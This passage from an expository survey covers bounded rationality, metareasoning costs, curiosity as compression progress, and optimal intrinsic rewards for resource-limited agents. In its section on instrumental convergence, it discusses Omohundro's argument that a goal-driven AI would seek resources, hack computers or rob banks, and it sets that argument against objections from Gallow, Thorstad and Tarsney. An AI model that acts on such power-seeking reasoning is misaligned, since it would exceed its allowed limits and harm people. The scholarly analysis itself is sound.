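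The shortcuts can still work well in practice. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) called the assumption that each computation is the last "untenable in general". Yet their program for the board game Othello soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs scored positions in the same way, but Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer.

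### The regress

The robot with the camera also needs time to calculate that analysing the image is worth 9 points. If this calculation takes 5 seconds, the delay subtracts 10 points, and the robot would do better to skip the calculation. It could first estimate whether the calculation is worth making, but that estimate takes time too, and a robot that had to justify every computation with an earlier one would never move.

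In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990), Horvitz and Breese study how to divide time between solving a problem and deciding how to solve it. If the relation between the two is known, the best division can be calculated in the same way as the split between the robot's vision and planning modules. But someone has to supply that relation and do the calculation.

The regress would matter little in practice if each level of reasoning took much less time than the one below, so that choosing what to think about took a moment and choosing how to choose took even less. Whether this is so depends on how hard metareasoning is, and computer scientists have proved several results about that.

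### How hard the choice is

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) studied three tasks that they expect most metareasoning systems to face in some form, and showed that all three are *NP-hard*. No known method solves any NP-hard problem in time guaranteed to grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

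In one task, an agent has to divide a fixed amount of time among several problems, each with its own anytime algorithm. Conitzer and Sandholm assume that the agent knows every performance profile exactly, so there is no uncertainty. Their example is a newspaper company that can use the hours before dawn to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With 5 hours, the company does best by spending 3 on one city and 2 on another, which saves 2.5 units. With 6 hours, it does best by dropping both of those cities and spending all 6 hours on the third, which saves 4.

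The difficulty comes from profiles that start flat. When algorithms need a setup period before they improve anything, the agent has to decide which setup periods to spend time on. This is like packing a knapsack with items of different sizes and values, a problem known to be NP-hard. When all the profiles show diminishing returns from the start, an efficient method exists. Dean and Boddy's scheduling works under this condition. Conitzer and Sandholm doubt that the condition usually holds for a whole profile, because an algorithm may need a setup period, and it may also get stuck, then progress again after switching to a different kind of improvement.

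Another task is to decide which of several actions to evaluate when there isn't time to evaluate them all. For example, a robot looking for metal can test one site for gold, another for silver and a third for copper before it digs at one of them. Just finding the best action to evaluate first is NP-hard, even if each action allows at most one test with two possible results and is worth −1, 0 or 1.

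In the last task, the agent has to find out what situation it is in. A robot at the edge of a gap knows it is facing a staircase, a hole or a canyon, each equally likely. Going down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but a wrong guess destroys the robot, so it walks away for 0 unless it is certain. It can check whether it is indoors, drop an object and listen for it to land, or see whether it can walk around the gap. With time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, for an expected value of 1/3. With time for two, it should drop the object first and choose the other test according to what it hears, for an expected value of 5/12. Starting with either of the other tests yields at most 1/3. A robot that looks only one test ahead will therefore wrongly start by checking whether it is indoors when it has time for two tests.

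This task is NP-hard even if each situation allows only one answer to each test. If answers can vary by chance, it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe this class is harder still.

These results all concern the worst case and exact solutions, so they don't rule out methods that are usually fast or that find nearly the best plan. Conitzer and Sandholm say they intend the results only as evidence that policies that are optimal under decision theory are not always feasible, not as an argument against metareasoning.

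In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) reach a result that at first looks more encouraging. Their agent acts in a world with known probabilities and costs, like a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At every step, it either follows its current plan or pauses to think while the world keeps changing. Its planning program is deterministic, always finishes, and can be stopped at any point to recommend an action. Under these assumptions, choosing when to think is the same kind of planning problem as choosing how to act, and solving it takes time at most polynomial in the planning program's full running time.

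This doesn't contradict Conitzer and Sandholm, because the two pairs of results measure difficulty against different things. Lin and colleagues start from a complete list of the world's states and let the agent's reasoning take up to some power of the full planning time. In Conitzer and Sandholm's tasks, a short description can stand for a huge number of situations. For example, 50 yes-or-no tests have about 10<sup>15</sup> possible sets of results, too many to list in practice.

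Lin and colleagues themselves call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". In their construction, each state combines a state of the world with a state of the planning program. If the rover's world has 1,000 states and the program passes through a million, there are a billion combinations. Listing the program's states may mean running it to the end, which would already solve the problem the rover was deciding whether to work on. The construction also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the program will proceed. Lin and colleagues conclude that metareasoning takes appreciably more computation than the planning it controls, so each level of the regress takes more computation than the one below it.

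Their own algorithms fall back on a shortcut like Russell and Wefald's. At each step, the agent assumes that it will never think again, but it repeats the calculation at the next step and may think again then. They report that this works well, especially when there is a lot to gain from good metareasoning.

### Leaving the choice to the program

The regress assumes that the agent has to justify each computation before running it, but a machine simply runs whatever program it has. Russell and Subramanian therefore judge the program. For a machine M, a set of environments **E** and the set L<sub>M</sub> of all programs that M can run, the bounded-optimal program is

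l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L<sub>M</sub>

where V(l, M, **E**) is the average value of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. The formula for perfect rationality looks the same, except that it maximises over every conceivable way of responding to the world, including responses that no program could calculate in time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must play tournament chess better than, or as well as, all the rest. That program's metareasoning may be crude, but it can't be too slow to be worthwhile, since any time it wastes has already lowered its score.

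Russell and Subramanian found such programs for a simple type of machine. Their example is a mail sorter that reads the postcode on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several reading rules, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When the machine detects the next letter, it uses the answer from the best rule that has finished.

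Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quick rule takes 1 second and finds the right bin with probability 0.5, and a slow rule takes 5 seconds and finds it with probability 0.9. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0. The table shows the expected value of three programs under different kinds of time pressure.

| Program | Next letter arrives after exactly 5 seconds | No deadline, but each second subtracts 0.05 | Next letter arrives at random within 10 seconds |
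|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule only | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Slow rule only | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Quick rule, then slow rule | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that running a single rule is always best when the deadline is known or when each second of delay lowers the value of the result by the same amount. When letters arrive at unpredictable times, it can be better to run a quick rule first so that the sorter has some answer ready, as with an anytime algorithm. Their dynamic programming method finds the best list of rules to run in order, and the designer applies this method before switching on the sorter.

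They then simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run. The machine did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best list of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The list's advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

The designer doesn't need to know in advance how good each rule is, because the machine can learn its rules from examples and estimate their accuracy. If each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and the accuracy estimates are off by at most ε<sub>q</sub>, the resulting program is within ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub> of the best program. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, it loses at most 0.04 per letter. This guarantee holds with high probability but assumes the running times and the distribution of arrival times are known.

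A program stops being strictly bounded optimal as soon as someone finds a way to save a single instruction that matters. Computer scientists face the same problem when they compare sorting methods, and they usually ignore constant factors. Russell and Subramanian take a similar approach in defining *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program has this property if there is a single constant k such that, for all problems above a certain size, the program on a machine k times as fast does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine.

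It is possible to build programs that meet the weaker standard under any kind of time pressure. The doubling method for contract algorithms shows why. Its last finished run always had at least a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline. This does little to help a robot that must get through a closing door with its old processor, but it lets a designer build components without knowing what deadlines they will face.

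Bounded optimality stops the regress inside the agent and moves the hard work to the designer, who has to know the machine, the environments and the value of each outcome, and then search for the best program. The search happens before the agent starts work, so even a week of searching doesn't delay any mail. But the search can still be too hard, and it was feasible for the mail sorter partly because the only programs allowed were fixed lists of rules.

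The proofs also assume that the machine starts afresh after each letter. If a robot spends 10 extra seconds today storing a map and saves 1 second on each of its next 100 deliveries, it saves 90 seconds overall. The mail-sorter model leaves out these later savings, as does a value of computation calculated for today's delivery alone. The general definition includes them because it scores everything that happens while the program runs.

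### One good reason

A designer who can't search through all programs can still pick a simple rule that suits the environment. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed one called *take-the-best* in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). An agent using this rule compares two options one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable clue. As soon as a clue favours one option, the agent chooses it without checking the remaining clues.

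Their test question was which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If a person recognises only one of the cities, the rule picks that one. Otherwise, it goes through clues such as whether a city is the national capital or has a team in the top football league. The rule never calculates whether another clue is worth checking, so no regress can start. AERA, an artificial agent built to work within fixed time and memory, likewise uses a priority rule to decide what to compute next.

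Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with five methods that combine all the available clues, including multiple regression, which gives each clue a statistically fitted weight. The task was to choose the larger of two cities, drawn from the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using up to nine clues. They simulated people who recognised different numbers of cities and knew different amounts about them. On average, take-the-best chose correctly in 65.8% of pairs and multiple regression in 65.7%, although take-the-best used less information.

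How well this carries over to other problems depends on the clues. If four clues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other three together, so ignoring them never changes the answer. If all four deserve the same weight, take-the-best will follow the first clue even when the other three point the other way. The simulated people also started with the right order of clues. Somebody had to work out that order, and an agent in a new environment would have to learn it or get it from a designer.

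*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes researchers in this tradition as wanting to abandon general principles of optimality in favour of collections of simple rules. But comparing take-the-best with regression still required a standard, which was the percentage of correct answers. Take-the-best could even be the bounded-optimal program for some machine and environment, but its success with German cities doesn't show that it is, because the experimenters compared it with only five alternatives.

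### Paying for information

Ortega and colleagues keep a general principle but change what the agent maximises. Their agent starts with a prior Q(a), the probability that it would choose each action a without deliberating. Deliberation shifts these probabilities towards better actions, and the theory charges for the shift:

expected utility − (1/β) × (information needed to move from Q to the new probabilities)

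The information is the average of ln[P(a)/Q(a)] under the new probabilities P. The choice that maximises the whole expression is

P(a) ∝ Q(a) · exp(β·U(a))

A higher β lets the agent process more information, so β represents the agent's resources. When β is zero, the agent follows its habits, and in the limit of infinite β, it always picks the best action.

Suppose a building has many thousands of routes, of which 10% are good (worth 1) and the rest are poor (worth 0), and the robot has no idea which are which.

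| β | Chance of taking a good route | Information used | Average number of routes inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 bits | 1 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.6 bits | 4.5 |
| 5 | 94% | 2.8 bits | 9.4 |
| no limit | 100% | 3.3 bits | 10 |

The last column comes from a procedure that produces exactly these probabilities. The agent draws a route at random from its prior, inspects it, and accepts it with probability exp(β(U − U\*)), where U\* is the highest utility possible. If it rejects the route, it draws another. Like Simon's house seller, it takes the first option that is good enough, but what counts as good enough depends partly on chance. It never has to list all the options or calculate the value of inspecting one more.

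Ortega and colleagues ran this procedure on a million options with utilities between 0 and 1, most of them well below the top. The number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to β, and each increase in effort improved the result less than the one before. By their formula, an agent with β = 10 inspects about 19 options on average and gets a utility of 0.89. With β = 100, it inspects about 200 and gets 0.99. The total number of options doesn't matter as long as the proportion of good ones stays the same.

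The procedure solves the problem of searching through too many options, but it assumes that inspecting an option reveals its utility with a small, fixed amount of effort. For many decisions, working out the utilities takes most of the effort. Information in this sense also doesn't measure processing time. Two problems can require the same shift in probabilities, and so the same number of bits, even if one takes a glance and the other an hour of calculation. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to interpret the theory's quantities. Psychologists have tested how well the theory describes people's choices.

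The designer has to supply both the prior and β. With a good prior, the robot already favours the right corridor and needs hardly any information to choose it. If β is too low, the robot will mostly follow its prior, and if β is too high, it will still be inspecting routes when the door closes. A robot that set β itself would have to work out the value of further searching, which would also take time.

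## Why limits on time, energy and data could give an agent motives

The methods so far need someone outside the agent to set the penalty for delay. If an engineer subtracts 5 points for each second instead of 2, the robot will hurry more, but it still has no reason of its own to hurry. Steunebrink and colleagues look for such a reason in the agent's limits on time, energy and data.

### The argument from scarce resources

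Their first premise is that a machine in the real world depends on energy, input and time, all of which are limited. They count materials and memory space as forms of energy. Input is everything the machine has observed since it was first switched on, and it is limited because the machine can't look everywhere at once. Time is measured by a clock outside the machine rather than in processor cycles, so a slow processor doesn't get more time before a deadline.

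The next premise is that the machine benefits from using less time, energy and input. If it saves time and energy, it often gains more from the present task, and it has more left for later tasks and for exploring. To use less input, it can compress its observations, which means finding regularities in them and using these to describe the same observations in fewer bits. A machine that finds a regularity has learned something that it may later use to save time and energy. The alternatives are to delete all its observations, which would leave it able to react only to the present moment, or to store everything, which Steunebrink and colleagues consider infeasible. They call a machine *efficient* if it uses less energy, *learning* if it compresses its input, and *effective* if it uses less time.

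A machine can save time and energy by finding a better sequence of actions, such as a smoother movement for picking up a cup. Finding one takes knowledge, which the machine can gain by exploring. It can also carry out the same sequence faster. Someone who has just learned to tie shoelaces may take ten seconds, and practice can cut this to three without teaching them anything new about knots. AERA does something similar through self-compilation, which re-encodes a reliable skill in a faster form.

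Steunebrink and colleagues call a machine's behaviour acceptable if it stays within set limits, such as a deadline or an energy budget. By this definition, a robot that gets through the fire door with a second to spare has succeeded and doesn't need to be faster. They still want every machine to have a drive to keep improving, because all resources eventually run out, people have a lot of work for machines to do, and people need some of the same resources. These are mostly the users' reasons. The robot may have its own reason to improve if it expects more deliveries, but Steunebrink and colleagues don't work out when it would have one.

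Despite the paper's title, a limited machine can lack such a drive. AERA, for example, works within fixed time and memory, yet its designers report that curiosity was not one of its founding principles and that it had no method for choosing what to explore. They propose adding such a method.

An agent that tries to save both time and energy also needs to decide how much energy each minute saved is worth, because it can usually finish sooner by using more energy, or save energy by going more slowly. A delivery robot with two hours of charge and one hour of work left should use the extra energy to save time. With half an hour of charge, it should slow down if this lets it make more deliveries before the battery runs out.

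### Curiosity as progress in compression

Using less is a workable goal for time and energy, but a poor one for input. A machine whose only goal was to keep its record of observations short could stay in a dark cupboard, where nothing it saw would change and a very short record would be enough. It also needs curiosity, so that it seeks out new observations.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of Steunebrink's co-authors, had proposed a solution in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). The agent keeps its observations, uses part of its computing time to find shorter descriptions of them, and receives a reward for every bit it saves. It then chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward of this kind. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, writes the reward as a difference. In its simplest form, it is

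curiosity reward = bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the new model

The agent must test both models on the same observations. If it tested the old model on yesterday's record and the new one on today's longer record, the extra data could hide what the agent had learned.

Suppose the robot's camera shows 1,000 squares, each light or dark, and the robot studies them for a minute (the numbers are invented).

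| What the robot sees | Bits before studying | Bits after studying | Curiosity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inside of a dark cupboard | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Random noise on a screen | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A tiled floor with an unfamiliar pattern | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

The floor needs 150 bits because the rule for the pattern takes 50 and locating each of the ten tiles that break it takes about 10. Once the robot knows the pattern, looking at the same floor again gives it no more reward. The screen never gives it any, although a robot rewarded for each wrong prediction would keep watching it. Steunebrink and colleagues use Schmidhuber's definition and measure progress per unit of time, so a pattern that the agent learns quickly is more interesting than one it learns slowly.

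The agent has to predict where it will make progress before it gets there. Schmidhuber's example is a room in which every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. After opening a few boxes, the agent can learn to open the next red one, even though it has never seen what is inside that one.

Schmidhuber also gives a version that counts the model's running time, in which halving the running time is worth as much as saving one bit. A model that is 3 bits longer but runs 16 times as fast scores 1 bit better. This version rewards the robot for faster predictions but not for faster deliveries.

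In his earlier papers, Schmidhuber recommends that the agent store everything if it can. He estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at a data rate comparable to a film's. He and his 2013 co-authors are less optimistic about machines, because sensors may improve faster than storage. The case for curiosity applies either way, mainly because a rule that shortens the record of the past usually also helps to predict the future, and an agent that predicts better can plan better.

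An effective machine uses less time and an efficient one uses less energy, but a curious one looks for more input if it can learn from it. The three drives are connected because knowledge may later save time and energy.

### A price for time that nobody set

An invented example shows how far an agent can get towards these motives without a built-in drive. Suppose the robot makes one delivery after another during a long shift. If it plans a delivery for t seconds, that delivery is worth 100·(1 − exp(−t/10)) points, and it then needs 5 seconds to get to the next one. Nobody subtracts anything for time. The robot only wants as many points as possible by the end of the shift, so it should maximise its average number of points per second:

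R(t) = 100·(1 − exp(−t/10)) / (t + 5)

| Planning time per delivery | Value of each delivery | Points per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 18.1 | 2.59 |
| 5 seconds | 39.3 | 3.93 |
| 8.6 seconds | 57.6 | 4.24 |
| 15 seconds | 77.7 | 3.88 |
| 30 seconds | 95.0 | 2.71 |

The best planning time is 8.6 seconds. At that point, more planning would add 4.24 points per second, which is exactly what the robot earns on average. Planning any longer would delay all the later deliveries for a smaller gain. The stopping rule is the same as before, but the loss of 4.24 points per second now comes from what else the robot could do with its time.

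Now suppose the robot can spend 60 seconds practising a planning method that works twice as fast, which changes the value of a delivery to 100·(1 − exp(−t/5)). After practising, it should plan each delivery for 5.7 seconds, and it will earn 6.36 points per second, 2.12 more than before. While practising, it gives up the 254 points it would have earned, and it needs about 120 seconds of work to make them up. The robot should therefore practise if the shift has more than three minutes left.

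This is an instrumental motive to be effective, and it follows from wanting points. A similar calculation gives a motive to be efficient. If the battery will run out before the shift ends, the robot should maximise points per unit of energy, and it may be worth using some energy now to learn a route that uses less.

The motive also gets weaker as the robot improves. Suppose that a second minute of practice would double the planning speed again. The robot would then earn 8.88 points per second, but it would give up 381 points by practicing for that minute and would need 151 seconds at the new rate to make up the loss. After a third doubling, making up the loss would take 201 seconds. Even a robot that planned instantly couldn't earn more than 20 points per second, because it would still need 5 seconds to reach each delivery. Steunebrink and colleagues mention a similar limit for skills that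 use motors, since many motors have a maximum speed.

### When the motive disappears

The robot has a reason to practise only if it will have enough similar tasks later. If this is its last delivery, the time it spends now takes no time away from later work, so it can plan until its battery runs low. A minute of practice would then help only if it improved this delivery more than a minute of ordinary planning would.

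The new method also has to keep working, an assumption that Steunebrink and colleagues state explicitly. They write that in an environment that responded completely at random, the best strategy would be random too. Most buildings are more predictable than that, but furniture moves and corridors close. The table shows what happens to a minute of practice when one thing in the example changes.

| Change | Points lost during practice | Extra points per second afterwards | Further work needed to repay it |
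|---|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | 2.12 | 120 seconds |
| Practice has a 50% chance of working | 254 | 1.06 on average | 240 seconds |
| Deliveries are a minute's drive apart | 65 | 0.18 | 352 seconds |
| The new method works for only 100 seconds on average | 254 | 2.12 while it works | Never, on average |

When deliveries are far apart, the robot spends most of its time driving, so faster planning helps less. But if it is waiting instead of driving, it can practise without losing working time. Steunebrink and colleagues propose a schedule of Work, Play and Dream, which leaves exploring and self-compilation mostly for times when the machine has no orders.

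Finally, the robot has to foresee that practice will help or learn this from experience. If it looks only at what it earns this minute, it sees practice only as a loss of 4.24 points per second. To see the benefit, it has to estimate how likely the practice is to work, how much faster it will become and how long the shift will last. These estimates take time too, so the robot again faces the problem of deciding how to decide. A robot that never finds out that improving would help has no motive to improve, even if it meets every other condition.

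### From saving resources to acquiring them

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied similar reasoning to almost all goal-directed systems. He listed efficiency first among four "drives" he expected self-improving systems to have (Omohundro, 2007). *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes these drives as instrumental subgoals that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

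His example is a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players. It will want better search algorithms, because finding and installing them takes effort once, while the benefit lasts for the rest of its life. It will also want them early, because delay can reduce the benefit. In the delivery robot's ten-minute shift, a minute of practice brings a net gain of 888 points at the start, but only 253 if the robot waits until halfway through.

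Omohundro also expects a rational system to follow what he calls the resource balance principle. If an extra unit of memory would help one part of the system more than another, the system should move memory to that part until an extra unit would be equally useful in both. The same applies to time, hardware and the effort put into proving theorems.

An agent that wants to use its resources better has the same kind of reason to want more of them. A second processor that doubled the delivery robot's planning speed would be worth up to 2.12 points per second, the same as the faster method. The robot would want whichever is easier to get. Omohundro expects the chess robot to look for money and computing power, and to break into computers and rob banks if nothing in its goal counts against doing so. The drive to save time, which looks harmless in comparison, rests on the same calculation.

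The case for working to become more efficient is most convincing when the improvements last. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, says that a system with better algorithms will perform better "forever". If that were true, almost any lasting improvement would eventually be worth the effort. A robot with a finite shift in a changing building has to check whether an improvement will stay useful for long enough. Omohundro does allow for some limits, since he expects a system to remove its own irrationalities only when this doesn't take too many resources.

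### Having a means and going after it

*Instrumental convergence* is the view that agents with very different goals will want the same means. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that it conflates the claim that something would be useful to an agent with the claim that it is rational for the agent to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the money is worth less to him than the time it would take to get it. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends not only on how useful it would be, but also on the effort, the risk of failure and the alternatives. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to improve its mind, since that would only delay the milk.

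The delivery robot's calculation already includes these downsides, and in the milk example, too little work remains to make the practice worthwhile. So this part of Gallow's objection shows why the claim about an instrumental motive has to include the conditions, but it doesn't refute that claim.

Gallow also tests whether an agent would be likely to want efficiency or resources if nobody knew anything about its goals. He imagines an agent with random desires, where each possible outcome gets a value independently of the others. Given any two options with different expected consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more options, some biases appear. An option with a predictable outcome takes its value from a single draw, while one with an uncertain outcome averages over many draws, so its value tends to be near the middle. The predictable option is therefore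 more often the best, and also more often the worst.

Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping more choices open for later and, in many decisions, towards preserving one's present desires. He finds none towards gaining resources or improving oneself. An agent may not be able to predict what it will choose after it becomes smarter, so the bias towards leaving less to chance may even count against self-improvement. Having more options isn't always an advantage, because they take longer to consider, which matters especially for an agent that is short of time.

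But random desires are a poor model of an agent with a job. If an agent values each outcome independently, it could love a world with 100 deliveries and hate one with 101. The delivery robot values each extra delivery, so saving time helps it. Gallow grants that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but he puts this aside to examine the argument of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumes that a superintelligent machine could want anything.

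Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice one for another. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He therefore distinguishes between seeking something at all and seeking it to a catastrophic degree. The weaker claim is enough to explain a minute of practice, but the case of the bank-robbing chess robot requires much stronger assumptions, including that the robot's goal gives no weight to anyone else.

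Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. Efficiency has a milder version of this problem. A method that saves both time and energy and gives the same result is better for almost any goal, but the value of a method that saves time and uses more energy depends on the agent's work and its battery.

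### Intrinsic motivation first

In the arguments so far, the agent aims for rewards, and curiosity or efficiency helps it get more of them. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) reverses this order, proposing that an animal's one permanent objective is to keep acting in varied ways. Temporary drives such as thirst serve that objective, and goals such as walking to a particular well serve the drives. Water is valuable because without it the animal would die and could no longer act.

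The review formalises this objective as maximising *action-state path entropy*, which roughly means keeping open as many different future sequences of actions and situations as possible. Its value function adds up two quantities over future steps:

entropy of the agent's choice of action + β × entropy of what happens next

Entropy measures how widely the possibilities are spread. An agent that is equally likely to choose any of four moves has 2 bits of action entropy, and one with a single possible move has none. β sets how much surprising outcomes count relative to varied actions, and later steps may count for less than earlier ones.

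Suppose a robot has enough charge for 10 moves and can choose among four directions at each one. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity only action entropy counts. If the robot wanders freely, it collects 20 bits and then stops for good. If it spends 5 moves going straight to a charger, it collects nothing on the way, but the new charge lets it make another 100 moves and collect 200 bits. It should therefore go straight to the charger, even though its behaviour is less varied on the way.

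Steunebrink and colleagues treat limits as the source of new motives, whereas the 2026 review describes bounded cognition and the body as constraints on a motive the agent already has. A robot of this kind would still have an instrumental reason to save energy, since more energy means more moves, but it would use the savings for variety. It would keep taking other routes, even slower ones, whereas the delivery robot settles on the fastest route once it has found it.

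The two approaches also use the word "intrinsic" differently. In the review, a reward is intrinsic only if it depends on the agent's own policy, meaning its probabilities of choosing each action. A built-in reward for each second saved would be extrinsic by that definition, because it depends only on the agent's actions and situation. Steunebrink and colleagues, however, would call the drive behind it intrinsic.

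The review cites rats that prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food, and monkeys that give up rewards for information that can't change the outcome. These findings count against the idea that animals explore only to get food in the near future. They don't show that all drives serve a single objective. Evolution could have produced separate drives because each was useful, as Barto and colleagues suggest for curiosity.

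The review also argues that an agent maximising extrinsic reward will end up repeating the same behaviour. That is fair for an agent that has fully learned an unchanging world, but an agent in a changing world may need to keep exploring. The review acknowledges that seeking variety can have strange consequences too. A gambler who wanted only to maximise path entropy could spend forever at a huge roulette wheel, because each spin would offer so many possible bets and outcomes. Schmidhuber's curious agent would get bored, because there is nothing to learn from a fair wheel.

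### Does curiosity need a reward of its own?

An agent can have a reason to explore even without a reward for learning. Suppose the delivery robot earns 4.24 points per second and could try an unfamiliar planning method. The new method has a 25% chance of earning 6.36 points per second and a 75% chance of earning only 2. Testing it takes 30 seconds and loses the robot about 35 points on average. Afterwards, the robot can keep whichever method is better, which earns it an extra 0.53 points per second on average. It would take about 65 seconds after the test to recover the expected loss, so if less time than that would remain, the robot should keep its current method.

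Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether this kind of exploration can appear in agents trained only to collect reward. Their agents used a small language model that took a record of past actions, observations and rewards as input and estimated the value of each next action. In one task, the agent chose among three options that each gave a reward with a different fixed probability. In the other, it had to find a goal on a small map with dangerous holes. The task stayed the same for a number of rounds and then changed. Scores were scaled so that 0 is the average result of choosing at random and 1 is the result of an agent that knows the best strategy.

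| Average number of rounds before the task changed | Three options | Map |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The agent also did worse with less memory. When Rentschler and Roberts shortened the record from 1,024 tokens (units of the model's input) to 256, the score on the map fell from 0.67 to 0.12. When it had three options, the agent still scored 0.55 with 64 tokens but did no better than chance with 32.

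These results fit the conditions in the delivery example, but they are weaker evidence about motives. Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly by total reward. When the task changes after every round, nothing the agent learns in one round can help in the next, so a low score shows that exploring couldn't increase the reward, but not whether the agent stopped exploring. The agents also learned from records of random actions that the experimenters had generated, so they didn't have to discover the benefits of exploring through their own curiosity.

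Foresight mattered less than expected. When training counted only the reward in the current round, the agent did about as well as before with three options, but it scored only 0.41 on the map. With three options, its choices varied a lot when it had little evidence and became more consistent as it gathered more. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to Thompson sampling, a standard method in which an agent chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that the option is best. An agent can therefore gather useful information without valuing it, because it varies its choices while uncertain.

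So curiosity doesn't always need its own reward, but having one changes when an agent stops exploring. An agent that explores only for the value of information stops when nothing it could learn would change its choices, while an agent rewarded for compression progress keeps going as long as it can learn something, even on its last delivery. The monkeys in the 2026 review are more like the second agent in this respect, since they gave something up to get information they couldn't use.

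An agent can even have a reason to avoid information. In one of Gallow's cases, a predictor who is never wrong gave the agent 100 paperclips yesterday if it foresaw that she would hand one over today. If she learns what it predicted, she will have no reason to hand one over, so she can expect to have received nothing. She does better to give up 90 paperclips to remain ignorant, hand over one and keep 9. This exception to the standard view that free information can't hurt is unusual, because it requires a perfect predictor and an agent who can't commit herself in advance. If she could commit, she would learn the prediction, hand over one paperclip anyway and keep 99.

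Designers usually give a limited agent a curiosity reward for a practical reason. *Driven by Compression Progress* grants that an ideal learner with enough computing time would discover curiosity by itself wherever it helped. An agent with a fixed number of operations per second may take far too long to do so, especially when outside rewards are rare, so Schmidhuber wants designers to build curiosity in from the start. The limits that make learning valuable also make it harder for the agent to discover that value. A separate training process can discover some of it for the agent. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) reports that a reward for seeking information can emerge from such training when it is useful for the agent's tasks.

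A built-in reward still needs the right weight. In Schmidhuber's theory, an agent can add its curiosity reward to its outside reward, so someone has to decide how many points a bit is worth. The robot could gain 850 bits from a minute of studying the tiled floor, or about 14 bits per second. If each bit counts as 1 point, the robot will stop delivering and study floors, because deliveries earn only 4.24 points per second. If each bit counts as 0.1 points, it will ignore the floor, but it may also ignore an equally complex pattern that would have saved it time on every later delivery. The two activities are equally attractive at about 0.3 points per bit, but setting that weight doesn't help the robot tell which patterns are useful. Steunebrink and colleagues want a person to supervise the machine while it explores, partly to suggest something more useful when it spends its time on patterns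 like the floor.

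## Simulated agents whose added rewards make up for their limits

A designer who doesn't know how many points a bit of learning should be worth can try many values in simulation and keep the best one. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg developed this idea into the *optimal reward problem*. The designer has one measure of success, such as the number of deliveries a robot makes, but the agent learns from a reward that may be quite different. The problem is to find the reward that makes this particular agent do best by the designer's measure.

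### One goal for the designer, another for the agent

As Barto and colleagues define it, the optimal reward is

r\* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in R

R is the set of rewards the designer is willing to consider, h is everything that happens during the life of an agent that learns from the reward r, and F(h) is the designer's score for that life. E is the average over chance and the environments the agent might live in. The formula resembles Russell and Subramanian's definition of the bounded-optimal program. A reward is one part of a program, and the designer searches for the best reward while keeping the rest of the program fixed.

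Because F scores a whole life, a reward can be good even if it only helps late in that life. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* uses an agent's total outside reward over its lifetime as the score. A lifetime can include many attempts at a task, so an agent can do badly in an early attempt and still score well if it learns something that helps in later ones.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that an agent's limits are why it can do better with a reward that differs from the designer's score. An unlimited agent could follow any rule for responding to what it has seen so far, and would always find the rule with the highest expected score. It would gain nothing from a different reward, which might lead it to another rule but not to one with a higher expected score.

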